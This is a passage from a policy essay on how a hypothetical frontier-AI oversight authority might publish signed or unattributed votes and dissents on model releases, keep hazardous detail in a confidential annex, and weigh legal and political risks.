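A dissent could also help an attacker. In the specimen, the minority points out that the trial was short and small, which is a weakness in the evidence but doesn't tell anyone how to get past the safeguards. The reviewer can ask whether each sentence would help someone who already has access to the model decide what to try next. If it would, the sentence belongs in the annex. The bird flu board published both sides of a 12–6 vote this way. But some members will object to a release because of one specific flaw, and the public will then learn little more than that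 they objected.

Named members may lose future jobs or face pressure from politicians, and no drafting rule can fix this. The authority would need fixed terms, dismissal only for serious misconduct, and a period after leaving in which members can't work for companies they have regulated. This restriction would put off some of the best candidates, especially young researchers, so the government might have to keep paying former members while it applies.

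Companies may sue, and their lawyers could quote a published dissent. In the United States, the authority might also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the release of an open model, or access to a model over the internet, would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials stop speech before it happens. American courts treat such restraints with suspicion. In a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind an order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The authority would be better prepared if it had written its reasons before anyone sued, instead of having to reconstruct them later.

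A company that expects publicity may also share less. The authority needs a legal power to demand evidence, and it should list unanswered questions in its report. The FRONTIER Act would exempt outside assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests once the government holds them, which might make companies franker with the assessors. A voluntary body has no good reply to this objection and would have to choose between publishing less and seeing less. It should probably agree to keep some of the evidence secret in return for access, but still publish its vote.

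After twenty decisions, the reports will probably all sound alike, as many official documents do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It proposes an independent body that would judge answers about the control of frontier AI by whether they include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or independently tested. An honest admission that nobody has used or tested a stop would also count. The authority could hold its own reports to the first three requirements. A condition such as "if risks increase materially" would fit any model, but the majority's promise to withdraw permission "if the larger trial estimates an increase of 10 points or more" is hard to copy into the next report without thinking.

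The proposed body would also publish an annual statement of its own funding, decisions and mistakes. The hypothetical authority could easily add such a statement. Readers could then see whether its conditions had worked across many models, which they can't learn from a review of one model.

### Two rival schemes

The authority could publish the arguments without names, or explain its decision only to the legislature.

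| | Signed votes and dissents | Unattributed votes and reasons | Disclosure to a legislature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public learns | The vote, the arguments and who made them | The vote and the arguments | The decision, and perhaps nothing else |
| Protection for members | Depends on secure terms | Moderate, since people may guess who wrote what | Strong, unless someone leaks |
| Who can find mistakes | Any specialist | Any specialist | Cleared legislators and their staff |
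| Best suited to | Members with secure jobs | Members who are easy to dismiss or lobby | Evidence too dangerous for any public summary |

Publishing votes without names still gives readers most of what they need. In the hypothetical case, the developer, doctors and outside scientists would see the trial results, the 4–3 split and the dispute over the burden of proof. As with Meta's Oversight Board, they could not follow each member's votes over time. The authority could partly fix this by publishing the names after a few years, perhaps with the transcript, but by then a member who had left to join the developer would have been working there for some time.

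Signed votes are the better choice for an authority whose members have secure terms. If their terms aren't secure, the unattributed scheme is a respectable second best, and much better than a bare announcement. The experiments offer some support for this, because public votes helped most when members had strong personal biases, but they didn't test voting by members whom a government could dismiss.

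Disclosure only to a legislature makes it easiest to share hazardous detail, and the confidential annex uses the same idea. On its own, it depends too much on a few politicians, who may miss a weak test or belong to the same party as the officials who want the model released. A statistician with the published figures could work out the 15-point margin of error in a few minutes and ask why the authority had tested only 80 people.
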